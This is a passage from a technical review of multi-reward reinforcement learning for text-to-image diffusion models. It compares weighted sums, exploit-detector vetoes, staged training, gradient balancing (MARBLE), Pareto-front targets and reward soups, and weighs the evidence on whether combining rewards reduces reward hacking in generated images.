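$$\bar z_{\text{pref}}=z_{\text{pref}}-v\,\max(z_{\text{pref}},0)$$

where $z_{\text{pref}}$ is the normalised preference score and $v$ is 1 if a detector fires and 0 otherwise. A score of +1.5 becomes 0, and a score of −0.5 stays as it is. An image without the exploit earns no bonus, so the generator cannot raise its reward simply by pleasing the detector. The veto leaves the checklist scores alone, though, so an image with garbled text can still have a positive advantage if it contains everything the prompt asked for.

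They compared each rule with a simpler version on 1,000 prompts, using Gemini 3.5 Flash to judge the trained FLUX.2-dev against the base model:

| Rule | Win rate, own preference model | Win rate, PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist of additions on all prompts | 60.5% | 52.0% |
| Checklist on strict prompts only | 64.2% | 58.1% |
| Detectors as an added reward | 52.6% | 41.9% |
| Detectors as a veto | 63.5% | 57.1% |

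The veto made the larger difference, and GPT-5.4's judgments also favored it by wide margins. The gate's benefit is less certain. With the researchers' own preference model, GPT-5.4's judgments showed a gain of only 0.6 points. Each configuration was trained only once, and the table reports its best checkpoint on these same prompts.

### Mixing prompts and separating the critic's predictions

Some rewards make sense only for some prompts. An OCR reward needs a prompt that asks for words in the image, and GenEval needs a list of objects. Liang and colleagues therefore draw prompts in equal numbers from three collections, one each for CLIP, HPS and GenEval. Each prompt carries a label for its reward type, which suggests that each generated image is scored only on that reward.

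If no image receives both scores, the second reward restrains the first only indirectly. The earlier argument for joint training relied on an image with a blank background losing on preference what it gained on OCR, which requires scoring the same image on both. With separate scores, training on HPS prompts has to make the shared network draw full scenes, and this change has to carry over to GenEval prompts. The network could in principle learn to draw rich scenes for HPS prompts and plain backgrounds for GenEval prompts, particularly since GenEval's short, formulaic prompts are easy to recognise.

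Mixed rewards also cause difficulty for a learned critic, which has to predict them. A typical HPS score is around 0.3, while Liang and colleagues' GenEval reward is either 0 or 1. A critic with one output has to fit both. They therefore kept one shared network and gave it a small separate output layer, or value head, for each reward. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, this improved all three scores:

| Critic | CLIP | HPSv2.1 | GenEval |
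|---|---|---|---|
| One shared head | 0.2804 | 0.3138 | 0.4238 |
| One head per reward | 0.2896 | 0.3441 | 0.4986 |

Separate heads make the predictions more accurate, but they do not put the rewards on a common scale. Liang and colleagues normalise the advantages over the whole batch but do not normalise the rewards themselves, so GenEval's larger swings may still dominate. Their results on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium are consistent with this. Their method scored much higher on GenEval than GRPO trained on the same mix (0.92 against 0.77), but lower on HPS (0.313 against 0.339). They also rank the methods by the plain sum of the three scores, which favours whichever method does best on GenEval.

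### Training in stages

Another way to avoid adding rewards is to optimise them in turn. Zheng and colleagues do this with a training method of their own, which MARBLE and Ban and colleagues also use. It needs neither a random sampler nor the probability of each denoising step. The generator makes an image by any sampler, mixes fresh noise into it, and predicts the velocity $v$, as in ordinary flow-matching training. The image's reward determines whether the network moves towards that velocity or away from it:

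$$\ell=r\,\|v^+-v\|^2+(1-r)\,\|v^--v\|^2$$

$$v^+=(1-\beta)v_{\text{old}}+\beta v_\theta,\qquad v^-=(1+\beta)v_{\text{old}}-\beta v_\theta$$

Here $v_\theta$ is the current network's prediction, $v_{\text{old}}$ is the prediction of the network that made the image, and $\beta$ is a constant that sets the strength of the change (a smaller $\beta$ means a larger change). The weight $r=\tfrac12+\tfrac{A}{2A_{\max}}$, limited to between 0 and 1, turns the advantage $A$ into a share. For a single image, the loss is smallest at

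$$v_\theta=v_{\text{old}}+\frac{A}{\beta A_{\max}}\,(v-v_{\text{old}})$$

Training moves the network towards reproducing images with a positive advantage and away from those with a negative one, while average images leave it unchanged. With GenEval as the only reward, the method raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score from 0.24 to 0.98 within 1,000 steps, whereas Flow-GRPO took over 5,000 steps to reach 0.95.

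With several rewards, the training alternates between them in stages. Zhao and colleagues report stages of 800, 300, 200, 200 and 100 iterations. Ban and colleagues reproduced the recipe with five stages of 30 steps each. Stages 1, 3 and 5 optimised PickScore, HPS v2 and the CLIP score together, stage 2 added GenEval, and stage 4 added OCR. The two accounts differ on the order of the later stages, but both schedules return to earlier rewards.

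That return is necessary because the generator forgets what it learned in earlier stages. While it trains on spelling, it is rewarded for drawing the right number of objects only if GenEval is still active. Researchers have to choose the order of the stages and the length and prompts of each one, and each additional reward makes the schedule longer. Training in stages also gives only partial protection against exploits, because an inactive reward cannot penalise an exploit when it appears. A later stage may undo some of the damage.

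### Combining gradients instead of scores

Zhao and colleagues argue that the weighted sum fails because most images are informative about only some of the rewards. A picture of a cat, for example, can't be used to judge spelling. An image with perfect lettering may be ordinary in every other way, so adding its scores together dilutes the high score for lettering.

Their method, MARBLE, keeps the rewards apart until the last moment:

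1. It scores a batch of images on all five rewards and normalises each reward separately for each prompt.
2. It computes a separate gradient $g_k$ for each reward, meaning the change to the network's weights that this reward alone calls for.
3. It rescales every gradient to length 1, which gives $\hat g_k=g_k/\|g_k\|$.
4. It looks for the weighted average of these gradients that has the smallest length:

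$$\alpha^*=\arg\min_{\alpha}\Big\|\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k\hat g_k\Big\|^2,\qquad \alpha_k\ge0,\quad\sum_k\alpha_k=1$$

5. It multiplies the resulting direction $d^*=\sum_k\alpha_k^*\hat g_k$ by the average length of the original gradients and updates the network. The KL penalty enters as a separate term.

The smallest average, $d^*$, satisfies $d^*\cdot\hat g_k\ge\|d^*\|^2$ for every $k$, so unless $d^*$ is zero, a small enough step along it improves every reward on that batch.

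In an example network with only two weights, reward A's gradient is $(10,0)$ and reward B's is $(-0.6,0.8)$. Their sum is $(9.4,0.8)$, and a small step in that direction lowers reward B because A's gradient is ten times as long. Rescaled to length 1, A's gradient is $(1,0)$, and the average of the two is $(0.2,0.4)$, which improves both rescaled rewards equally. With two rewards, the shortest weighted average of unit-length gradients always gives each a coefficient of one half, so the search in step 4 adds nothing beyond averaging the rescaled gradients from step 3.

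The search matters when there are three or more rewards. If a third reward C agrees exactly with A, the equal average becomes $(0.47,0.27)$, which again points slightly against B because A and C together have two thirds of the weight. The smallest average is still $(0.2,0.4)$, which gives B half the weight and leaves A and C to share the other half.

This may explain the coefficients that Zhao and colleagues observed. GenEval's coefficient often rose to around 0.3, above the equal share of 0.2, while HPS v2's stayed below 0.2 for most of training. They suggest that the method gives more weight to rewards that are harder to improve. The same pattern would appear if PickScore, HPS v2 and the CLIP score mostly pushed the model toward similar changes and so split the weight among themselves.

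To show that the weighted sum causes conflict, Zhao and colleagues measured the cosine between the update and each reward's own gradient. A negative value means that the update works against that reward:

| Measure | Plain average of gradients | MARBLE |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the worst-served reward | −0.13 | 0.37 |
| Average cosine over the five rewards | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Batches where the update opposed some reward | 80% | 0% |

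The 80% is four batches out of five, so the true share could be anywhere from under 30% to almost 100%. The inequality above guarantees MARBLE's 0%, so measuring it adds no new information.

The guarantee also covers only a small part of the training. Computing five gradients at every step cut the speed to 0.56 times that of the weighted sum. MARBLE therefore solves for the coefficients only every tenth step and smooths them over time. For the nine steps in between, it uses the fact that the advantage enters the loss above linearly. Averaging the five losses gives the same gradient as one loss with the averaged advantage

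$$\bar A=\sum_k\bar\alpha_kA_k$$

where $\bar\alpha_k$ are the smoothed coefficients. This brings the speed back to 0.97 times that of the weighted sum. It also means that for nine steps in ten, MARBLE is itself a weighted sum, of separately normalised rewards with slowly changing weights.

The variants that Zhao and colleagues trained make it possible to estimate what each part contributes:

| Method | GenEval | OCR | PickScore | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward |
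|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, normalised afterwards | 0.92 | 0.91 | 21.53 | 0.300 | 1.16 |
| Separate normalisation, equal weights | 0.86 | 0.89 | 22.64 | 0.346 | 1.45 |
| MARBLE, solved at every step | 0.92 | 0.92 | 21.32 | 0.301 | 1.17 |
| MARBLE, solved every tenth step | 0.93 | 0.96 | 22.62 | 0.355 | 1.52 |
| Zheng and colleagues' stages | 0.94 | 0.91 | 23.80 | 0.331 | 1.49 |

The weighted sum did well on the two verifiable rewards and poorly on the preference scores, as one would expect if rewards that range from 0 to 1 outweigh the others. Normalising each reward separately and weighting them equally recovered most of the difference on the preference scores but did worse on GenEval and OCR. MARBLE's adaptive weights recovered those losses. The version closest to the theory, which recomputed its coefficients at every step, did no better than the weighted sum, so removing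 gradient conflict on each batch was not enough to produce the improvement. Zhao and colleagues attribute this result to coefficients that fluctuate from batch to batch.

MARBLE also needs some tuning. With much less smoothing, its OCR score dropped from 0.96 to 0.80. The best results came from switching to equal weights near the end of training, which is itself a small hand-made schedule. In a blind test, 20 people rated the quality of 30 images per method from 1 to 5. MARBLE averaged 4.41, the staged model 3.58 and the weighted sum 2.79.

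### Selecting images on the Pareto front

An older approach combines rewards without weights. For each prompt, it finds the Pareto front, the set of images that no other image beats on one reward without scoring lower on another. Parrot, a 2024 method, used this front to choose which samples to learn from. According to Ba and colleagues, it also trained a second network to expand the prompts.

Dominance depends only on which image scores higher on each reward, so the rewards' different scales don't affect it. In the table of four images above, only image 2 is on the front, and multiplying every HPS score by a thousand wouldn't change that.

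Ignoring the size of differences also has a serious drawback, because an image with the highest score on one reward is on the front however low its other scores are, unless another image ties with it on that reward. Among the three invented images used earlier to discuss how a second reward could help, the front consists of the blank image, which scored highest on OCR, and the malformed one, which beat the good image on both rewards. Both are exploits, and the good image is excluded.

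The front also becomes less selective with each added reward. If the rewards are independent, about 4 of 24 images are on the front with two rewards and about 12 with four, so half the group then counts as best.

### A separate target for each prompt

Ba and colleagues use Pareto fronts as targets instead of filters, because the highest achievable score differs between prompts. They generated 50 images for each of 20 prompts and found that the ICT scores covered clearly different ranges. Acceptable images for one prompt may never reach a score that is ordinary for another.

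Earlier methods, they argue, ignore this by minimising a loss with one target for all prompts:

$$\mathcal L(x)=C-\sum_kw_kR_k(x)$$

The constant $C$ stands for the highest total any image could get. If no acceptable image for a prompt can score that high, training keeps pushing the model toward a higher score even after it generates the best acceptable images. The model can then score higher only by exploiting the reward.

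The argument is right about the danger, but the constant $C$ does not cause it. The gradient of a constant is zero, so any other value would give the same model. The pressure comes from maximising the score without a stopping point. GRPO has no such constant and compares images only within a prompt, but it also keeps rewarding whichever image scores highest. Setting a separate target for each prompt, at which training stops, could help.

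Before training, this method has the base model make 50 images for each prompt, and those on the Pareto front become that prompt's targets. During training, it takes new images that every target dominates and matches them to the targets by optimal transport, which finds the matching with the smallest total squared distance between the new images' scores and the targets' scores.

Suppose the front has two images with scores $(0.4,0.9)$ and $(0.9,0.4)$, and the generator has made two with $(0.2,0.4)$ and $(0.4,0.2)$. Matching each new image to the target with similar strengths gives a total squared distance of $0.29+0.29=0.58$, while the opposite matching gives $0.49+0.49=0.98$. The matching with the smaller total pulls each image towards the trade-off it already resembles, so the images don't all have to move towards the same compromise. The actual method can also match an image partly to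 several targets.

Squared distances bring back the scale problem unless the rewards are rescaled first. For one of Ba and colleagues' prompts, the standard deviation was 0.09 for ICT scores and 0.0006 for HP scores. Without rescaling, a typical difference in ICT would count 22,500 times as much as a typical difference in HP.

In a later phase, after a vision-language model has removed the rewards it rates as unreliable, the better images in the current batch become the targets. This lets the generator surpass the base model's best images, but it also removes the fixed ceiling. All the training backpropagates through the rewards, so the method cannot currently use an object counter or a text reader.

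Replacing one global target with prompt-specific ceilings achieved little on its own, and most of the gain came from other steps. In one comparison, Ba and colleagues trained towards these ceilings without optimal transport, and 28% to 30% of the images matched or beat the base model's on both ICT and HP, compared with 26% to 30% for ordinary weighted sums. Adding optimal transport towards the precomputed fronts raised the rate to 34%, removing unreliable rewards raised it to 39%, and the later phase raised it to 48%.

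### Merging separately trained models

All these methods train one model on several rewards. A reward soup trains one model per reward and averages them afterwards. The models usually differ from the base model only in a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, so the average is cheap to compute:

$$\theta_{\text{soup}}=\theta_{\text{base}}+\sum_kw_k\,\Delta\theta_k$$

Here $\Delta\theta_k$ is the adapter trained on reward $k$. The developer can choose the weight on each adapter after training and try many combinations without retraining. The scale problem largely disappears because each reward was optimised alone. But training on one reward isn't constrained by the others, so each adapter can learn its own exploits, and averaging the adapters can only dilute them.

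In Ba and colleagues' comparison, an equal soup of four adapters did about as well as joint training with equal weights. The soup matched or beat the base model on both ICT and HP for 27.0% of images and on all four rewards for 11.2%, compared with 26.6% and 12.7% for joint training. It is hard to explain why a soup with no HPS adapter beat the base model on HPS for 83% of images, when the two adapters it contained did so for only 49% and 57% on their own.

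Soups and joint training can also be combined. Ban and colleagues averaged two FLUX.2-dev adapters, each trained on the full mix of rewards, one with the exploit detectors and one without. The two models clearly lost to the base model on 204 and 234 of the 1,000 test prompts, with only 92 in common. With PickScore as the preference reward, the merged model won 62.6% of Gemini-judged comparisons with the base model, while the two original models won 58.1% and 57.1%. Averaging two checkpoints from a single run gave only 56.1%, so the benefit probably came from the difference between the two reward mixes.

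## Does joint training reduce reward hacking in experiments?

After the same number of training steps, a model trained on several rewards usually makes better-looking images than one trained only on a reward from an object detector or a text reader. In most studies it also scores lower on the main reward, and long runs still end in visibly damaged images. The added rewards may therefore block exploits, or they may only slow training. Telling these apart would require comparing models that have reached the same score on the main reward. The main studies of joint training did not set out to make this comparison, but results from two separate papers allow a rough version of it.

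### Fuller scenes and more realistic images

Liang and colleagues added the preference reward HPS to GenEval and compared example images. The model trained on GenEval alone often left out the background, while the model trained on both rewards kept the objects and gave them richer, more natural surroundings. They think the second reward makes hacking milder and delays it but does not eliminate it. They recommend stopping early because the model can still come to rely mainly on shortcuts if training runs long enough.

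The example images are the only evidence for this claim. Liang and colleagues report no held-out metric for the comparison and no GenEval score for the model trained on these two rewards. The images could differ because of the second reward, or because the joint run had made less progress on GenEval. Their published scores for joint training come from a different mix of rewards, which also includes the CLIP score.

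Hong and colleagues provide numbers, but for Janus-Pro-1B, which is not a diffusion model. They trained it on HPS, on an object detector, and on both together. These are its grades on WISE, the benchmark that requires some knowledge of the world:

| Rewards in training | Consistency with prompt | Realism | Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.2420 | 0.3550 | 0.3790 |
| HPS | 0.2960 | 0.4515 | 0.6115 |
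| Object detector | 0.2905 | 0.4100 | 0.4395 |
| HPS and object detector | 0.3185 | 0.4805 | 0.5960 |
| ORM | 0.3210 | 0.4750 | 0.5060 |
| Four rewards (T2I-R1) | 0.3370 | 0.4945 | 0.5675 |

Training on both rewards gave better realism and consistency than training on either one alone, and lost little of the beauty that HPS had added. Hong and colleagues also found that the scores they tracked rose more steadily and moderately during joint training. The rewards seem to complement each other, since HPS improves the look of a scene and the detector improves its contents.

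The gain is modest, though. Training on ORM alone, a vision-language model that judges whether an image matches its prompt, gave nearly the same realism and consistency. On this generator, replacing a weak reward with a better one helped about as much as adding a second reward. T2I-R1, which adds ORM and a question-answering model to HPS and the detector, had the best realism and consistency, but it uses a separate training recipe that may differ in more than its rewards.

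None of the single-reward runs fell below the base model, so by that threshold there was no reward hacking for a second reward to prevent. HPS training made the larger Janus-Pro worse, so that model would be a better test.

The sample images are less encouraging than the grades. Joint training still produced oversaturated colours, which Hong and colleagues attribute to a remaining bias towards HPS. It also still produced malformed objects, and the score from their detector for such faults did not rise meaningfully. Neither reward reliably penalises these faults, so adding the two rewards together does little to discourage them.

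### What the main reward loses

Liang and colleagues trained two generators for 300 iterations, either on one reward (CLIP, HPSv2.1 or GenEval) or on all three with equal weights. Each cell below gives the score after training on that reward alone, then the score after joint training. The percentage is the joint run's gain over the base model as a share of the single-reward run's gain.

| Generator and method | CLIP | HPSv2.1 | GenEval |
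|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, GRPO | 0.3342 → 0.2811 (51%) | 0.3779 → 0.3474 (85%) | 0.5888 → 0.4688 (72%) |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, learned critic | 0.3431 → 0.2896 (55%) | 0.3912 → 0.3441 (78%) | 0.6392 → 0.4986 (71%) |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, GRPO | 0.3006 → 0.2803 (72%) | 0.3604 → 0.3392 (89%) | 0.9620 → 0.7705 (75%) |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, learned critic | 0.3029 → 0.2772 (66%) | 0.3642 → 0.3130 (73%) | 0.9758 → 0.9241 (93%) |

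Joint training lowered all twelve scores. Liang and colleagues attribute the slower progress to partial conflict between the rewards. DDPO, the older policy-gradient method, did worse still. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it had trained successfully on CLIP alone and on HPS alone, but it diverged on the mix of rewards.

The joint model could fall behind on GenEval even without conflict between the rewards, because it may train on fewer GenEval images. The joint runs split the prompts equally among the three rewards. If a joint iteration produces as many images as a GenEval-only iteration, only a third of them come from GenEval prompts. After 300 joint iterations, the model would have trained on as many GenEval images as a GenEval-only run uses in 100.

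He and colleagues saw a similar slowdown with text. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the reward

$$R=0.8\,R_{\text{OCR}}+0.1\,R_{\text{aesthetic}}+0.1\,R_{\text{ImageReward}}$$

without a KL penalty, and compared it with GARDO, their own method, which optimises OCR alone. The mixed reward raised the OCR score much more slowly. They present this as evidence that GARDO is superior to training on several rewards.

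He and colleagues publish only the OCR curve for the mixed run, so their result shows only how quickly the OCR score rose. We would also expect slower progress on OCR if the extra rewards were working. Some of the OCR gain in ordinary training comes from enlarging the letters and emptying the scene, and a model that avoids those shortcuts has to improve its spelling in harder ways. Checking whether this happened would require PickScore or HPSv3 scores for the mixed run. The aesthetic score and ImageReward could not serve as held-out metrics because the run trained on both.

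The weight of 0.8 does not cause the slowdown by itself. If GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, multiplying a lone reward by 0.8 changes nothing. What matters is how much the other rewards vary within a group. Suppose OCR scores have standard deviation $\sigma$, and the two other terms, after weighting, have a combined standard deviation of $s$ and are independent of OCR. The correlation between an image's advantage and its OCR score is then

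$$\frac{0.8\,\sigma}{\sqrt{(0.8\,\sigma)^2+s^2}}$$

Suppose $s=0.05$, an invented value. Early in training, when some images spell the words correctly and others contain gibberish, $\sigma$ might be 0.3 and the correlation 0.98, so the auxiliary rewards hardly matter. Once nearly every image is legible, $\sigma$ might fall to 0.05 and the correlation to 0.62, so the auxiliary rewards have much more influence over which images training reinforces. This slows the last few points of improvement in OCR score, but it happens when a model trained on OCR alone could benefit most from reward hacking.

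Ba and colleagues found an even larger loss with four learned rewards and reward backpropagation. After training on the preference score HP alone, 90% of images scored higher on HP than the base model's images. After training on all four rewards, 52% to 57% did, depending on how the rewards were weighted. Only 44% to 47% of images from the four-reward runs scored higher on CLIP, so most did no better than the base model's on one of the rewards used in training.

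Zhao and colleagues show that the loss can be small. MARBLE, which balances the gradients of five rewards, reached 0.94 on GenEval and 0.96 on OCR with a single model. Their comparison models, each trained with Flow-GRPO on one reward, reached 0.95 and 0.92. However, MARBLE builds on a faster training method, and Zheng and colleagues, who developed that method, reached 0.98 when they trained on GenEval alone.

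### Why equal steps are not a fair test

Most of these studies compare models after a fixed number of steps, or at whatever checkpoint looked best. If hacking gets worse as the main reward rises, anything that slows the rise will seem to reduce hacking. A lower learning rate would pass the same test. These invented numbers show the problem, with image quality on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Step | GenEval, single reward | Quality, single reward | GenEval, joint | Quality, joint |
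|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.77 | 7.0 | 0.50 | 6.8 |
| 200 | 0.90 | 6.4 | 0.66 | 6.9 |
| 300 | 0.96 | 5.5 | 0.77 | 7.0 |

At step 300, the joint model's images are much better than the single-reward model's, with a quality score of 7.0 against 5.5. But the single-reward model had already matched the joint model's step-300 GenEval score and quality at step 100, so a developer could have stopped there and got the same result with a third of the training. Joint training would offer more protection than early stopping if its quality at a GenEval score of 0.77 were, say, 7.6, because no checkpoint of the single-reward run combines that score with that quality.

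Comparing runs at equal scores therefore tests whether joint training does better than early stopping, which requires no extra resources. Liang and colleagues compared runs with and without the KL penalty at similar rewards, found similar hacking, and concluded that the penalty mainly changes how long hacking takes to appear. Their claim that joint training delays hacking also needs to be checked at similar rewards.

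In Liang and colleagues' GRPO experiments, the joint model scored 0.7705 on GenEval when the single-reward model had reached 0.9620. The single-reward model must have passed 0.77 earlier in training, and its images may still have had backgrounds then, so the joint model's fuller scenes may only reflect weaker optimisation. That explanation is less convincing with the learned critic, where the gap is much smaller (0.9241 against 0.9758). Liang and colleagues also report that the shortcuts can appear very early when GenEval is the only reward. If the backgrounds had already disappeared at a low score, stopping sooner would not have preserved them, and the fuller scenes would be a real benefit of adding HPS. Comparing images from both models at 0.77 and at 0.92 could settle the question, and would need no further training if the checkpoints were saved.

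Some held-out metrics can still be unfair when models are compared at the same main-reward score. A run that includes HPS will probably raise PickScore and ImageReward too, so human judgments, or metrics unlike any of the training rewards, are a better test. This comparison is also possible only at scores both models reach. If a developer needs 0.96 on GenEval and the joint run stops at 0.77, its good images at 0.77 are of little use.

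### A comparison at equal scores across two papers

*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists results for older methods trained on one reward at a time. One of these is DiffusionNFT, developed by Zheng and colleagues, which MARBLE builds on. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 0.92 on GenEval after DiffusionNFT training on that reward alone. It also scored 0.92 when Zhao and colleagues trained it with DiffusionNFT on a weighted sum of five rewards.

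The two papers give almost the same scores for the base model, including a PickScore of 22.34 in both, so their measurements appear comparable. The training runs may still differ in length, batch size and KL penalty. The base-model rows below use Zhao and colleagues' figures:

| Model | GenEval | OCR | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, without guidance | 0.24 | 0.12 | 5.13 | −0.58 | 20.51 |
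| Base model, with guidance | 0.63 | 0.59 | 5.36 | 0.85 | 22.34 |
| DiffusionNFT, GenEval only | 0.92 | – | 5.30 | 0.63 | 22.07 |
| DiffusionNFT, weighted sum of five | 0.92 | 0.91 | 6.15 | 1.16 | 21.53 |
| DiffusionNFT, OCR only | – | 0.97 | 4.89 | −0.81 | 20.53 |
| MARBLE, five rewards | 0.94 | 0.96 | 6.59 | 1.53 | 22.83 |

Neither study trained on the aesthetic score or ImageReward. At a GenEval score of 0.92, both scores were clearly higher after joint training than after training on GenEval alone. The GenEval-only model's low ImageReward does not seem specific to one laboratory. He et al. ran DiffusionNFT on GenEval without a KL penalty and got an ImageReward of 0.62 at a GenEval score of 0.94.

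The joint model scored lower on PickScore, however, than both the guided base model and the model that had never trained on PickScore, even though PickScore was one of its five training rewards. In Zhao and colleagues' blind test, people also rated the weighted-sum model's images well below those of the model trained in stages, although the weighted-sum model had a slightly higher aesthetic score (6.15 against 6.01). At equal GenEval scores, then, adding four rewards in a plain weighted sum improved some measures of quality and worsened others.

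MARBLE's results are better throughout. Its OCR score is almost the same as the OCR-only model's, and its ImageReward is 1.53 instead of −0.81. At first sight, this is a major success for joint training.

Much of that gap probably comes from classifier-free guidance, a sampling technique that strengthens the prompt's influence. DiffusionNFT trains and samples without it. The unguided base model already scores −0.58 on ImageReward and 20.51 on PickScore, very close to the OCR-only model. Training on OCR alone did some harm, but mostly it did not compensate for the missing guidance. Preference rewards can compensate because they teach the model to produce the kind of picture that guidance would otherwise provide.

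Figures for a related method, advantage weighted matching (AWM), support this explanation. Zhu and colleagues report that AWM trained on OCR alone reached an OCR score of 0.97 without guidance and 0.96 with it. The held-out scores were higher with guidance, at 0.96 versus −0.64 for ImageReward and 22.36 versus 20.82 for PickScore. So with guidance, a model trained on a single reward had a very high OCR score and held-out scores about as good as the base model's, although they saw oversaturated colours and a stylised look in its images.

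Guidance also affects Liang and colleagues' results, because they switched it off in all their experiments. Some of the improvement from adding HPS may be polish that guidance would have supplied. The lack of guidance is unlikely to explain the missing backgrounds, however, because images from Flow-GRPO models trained on GenEval also lack them, and those models start from the guided base model.

Zhao and colleagues' own table contains another near match. Their GenEval-only model, trained with Flow-GRPO, scored 0.95 on GenEval, against 0.94 for MARBLE:

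| Model | GenEval | OCR | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, with guidance | 0.63 | 0.59 | 5.36 | 0.85 | 3.03 |
| Flow-GRPO, GenEval only | 0.95 | 0.66 | 5.32 | 1.06 | 3.18 |
| Flow-GRPO, OCR only | 0.66 | 0.92 | 5.32 | 0.95 | 3.15 |
| Flow-GRPO, PickScore only | 0.54 | 0.68 | 5.90 | 1.29 | 3.37 |
| MARBLE, five rewards | 0.94 | 0.96 | 6.59 | 1.53 | 3.52 |

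MARBLE scores highest on all three held-out metrics. Zhao and colleagues count HPSv2.1 as a fourth held-out metric, but they trained on its earlier version, HPS v2. The single-reward models trained on GenEval and OCR show hardly any sign of hacking on these metrics. Their aesthetic scores are just below the base model's, and their other two scores are higher than the base model's. MARBLE therefore added the gains of preference training to those of the verifiable rewards, rather than repairing damage caused by single-reward training.

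The PickScore-only model is the more useful comparison because it was also trained on a preference reward. Its GenEval score fell from 0.63 to 0.54, so it became worse at drawing the requested objects. MARBLE kept its object accuracy and had higher held-out scores than the PickScore-only model. This is a practical advantage of joint training, although the retained accuracy is unsurprising because GenEval was one of MARBLE's rewards.

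### Four learned rewards

In the experiments above, the verifiable reward leaves most of the image unchecked, so a preference reward can help by judging the rest. Ba and colleagues instead combined four learned scorers. Their results are indirect evidence about reinforcement learning, because they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo by reward backpropagation, which can lead to different exploits than a policy gradient. The first two columns of scores give the joint domination and collapse rates, which are the percentages of images that did better and worse than the base model's on the four rewards taken together. The last three columns are held-out metrics.

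| Rewards in training | Better on all four | Worse on all four | Aesthetic score | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | 6.277 | 22.744 | 1.150 |
| ICT | 7.66 | 10.17 | 6.278 | 22.726 | 1.149 |
| HP | 13.73 | 4.11 | 6.288 | 22.769 | 1.169 |
| CLIP | 8.09 | 9.07 | 6.277 | 22.740 | 1.153 |
| HPS | 8.03 | 3.06 | 6.344 | 22.690 | 1.179 |
| All four, 1:1:1:1 | 12.68 | 3.19 | 6.284 | 22.690 | 1.146 |
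| All four, 2:3:2:3 | 13.42 | 2.57 | 6.285 | 22.684 | 1.164 |
| All four, 2:2:3:3 | 12.62 | 2.76 | 6.279 | 22.693 | 1.157 |
| All four, 4:4:1:1 | 12.44 | 3.74 | 6.304 | 22.705 | 1.157 |

The weights are in the order ICT, HP, CLIP, HPS. At equal weights, the collapse rate was 3.19%, far below the rates for ICT or CLIP alone but no better than the 3.06% for HPS alone. The test set, Parti-Prompts, has 1,632 prompts, so the difference between 3.19% and 3.06% is two images. Even the lowest joint rate, 2.57%, means only eight fewer collapsed images than HPS alone, a difference that could easily be chance.

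The collapse rate is also biased in favor of any run that raises HPS. At equal weights, 83% of images scored higher on HPS than the base model's, so at most 17% could count as worse on every reward, regardless of how they looked. The low collapse rates in the joint runs may come mainly from the HPS reward, which the HPS-only run also uses.

Joint training has no clear advantage on the held-out metrics either. Training on HP alone gave higher PickScore and ImageReward scores than any of the four mixes, and training on HPS alone gave higher aesthetic and ImageReward scores than any of them. Every mix scored slightly below the base model on PickScore. All these differences are small. The largest PickScore loss was 0.06, whereas Liu and colleagues' training on PickScore changed it by about 1.6. Ba and colleagues report each of these models at its best checkpoint, so the results don't show damage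 from later in training.

They also asked ten people to compare their own method, which matches images to a Pareto front and drops unreliable rewards, with several of the other models. The prompts came from DiffusionDB, a collection of real users' prompts. People preferred the new method's images in:

- 79.57% of comparisons with the 2:3:2:3 joint model
- 76.34% of comparisons with the base model
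- 74.19% of comparisons with the HPS-only model
- 61.29% of comparisons with the HP-only model

Nobody compared the joint model directly with the base model or with a single-reward model. But each was compared with the same other model, and the joint model did worst. Under the usual Elo assumptions, these figures imply that people would prefer the base model to the joint model about 55% of the time, and the HP-only model to the joint model about 71% of the time.

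The first of these estimates is too uncertain to show that joint training made the images worse. Ba and colleagues drew 300 prompts, but all their published win rates match whole numbers out of 93. For example, 79.57% is 74 out of 93, and 76.34% is 71 out of 93. Each rate is therefore probably based on 93 judgments, with a margin of error of eight to ten percentage points. The joint model and the base model differ by three judgments, while the joint model and the HP-only model differ by 17, which is unlikely to be chance.

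On this evidence, a developer would have done better to train on HP alone than to combine all four rewards. Adding the other three seems to have weakened a good training signal. But the developer would have needed to know that HP was the right choice. HPS is also a preference reward, and people judged the HPS-only model about the same as the joint model.

### What happens in longer runs

Ba and colleagues used the domination rate to track their models over time. The single-reward models soon collapsed on this measure. The jointly trained models also deteriorated severely while all four rewards were still active, so the extra rewards did not stop the decline.

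Their own method begins with joint training on all four rewards, and its log shows how the damage developed. A vision-language model inspected the images every 100 steps:

1. At step 200, it found oversaturated colours, distorted sharpness and vertical stripes, which are typical of HPS. The system removed HPS and returned to the checkpoint from step 100.
2. With three rewards left, training ran without visible faults through step 500. At step 600, textures became pixelated and details degraded, which is typical of CLIP. The system removed CLIP and went back to step 500.
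3. With only ICT and HP left, the judge found no further breakdown up to step 800.

ICT, HP and CLIP were all active at step 200 but did not prevent the damage that the judge attributed to HPS. Training became more stable as the system removed rewards, the opposite of what we would expect if each additional reward prevented more exploits. But the log comes from a single run, and the judge's instructions named the typical damage from each reward, so its attributions are not independent evidence.

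The training method may matter as much as the number of rewards. Ba and colleagues repeated the 2:3:2:3 mix with ReFL, another backpropagation method. The collapse rate was 7.45%, compared with 2.57% under DRaFT, the method they used in their other experiments. That gap is larger than the gap between any two of their four sets of weights.

Training on five rewards did not always prevent reward hacking in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. They report that the version of MARBLE that recalculates its weights at every step can produce visible artifacts late in training while the average reward is still rising, a typical sign of reward hacking. The final version, which uses smoother weights, scored much higher, but this does not show that the artifacts are gone, because scores were also rising when the artifacts appeared.

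## Does it matter which rewards are combined?

Training on two well-chosen rewards can work better than training on four. Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro-1B on HPS and a reward for images free of malformed objects, and GPT-4o gave the results a realism grade of 0.576. T2I-R1, which trains the same generator on HPS and three other rewards, got 0.495. So what the rewards penalise may matter more than how many there are. For diffusion models the evidence is less direct, and some of it depends on how researchers decided which rewards were good.

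### Faults that most rewards miss

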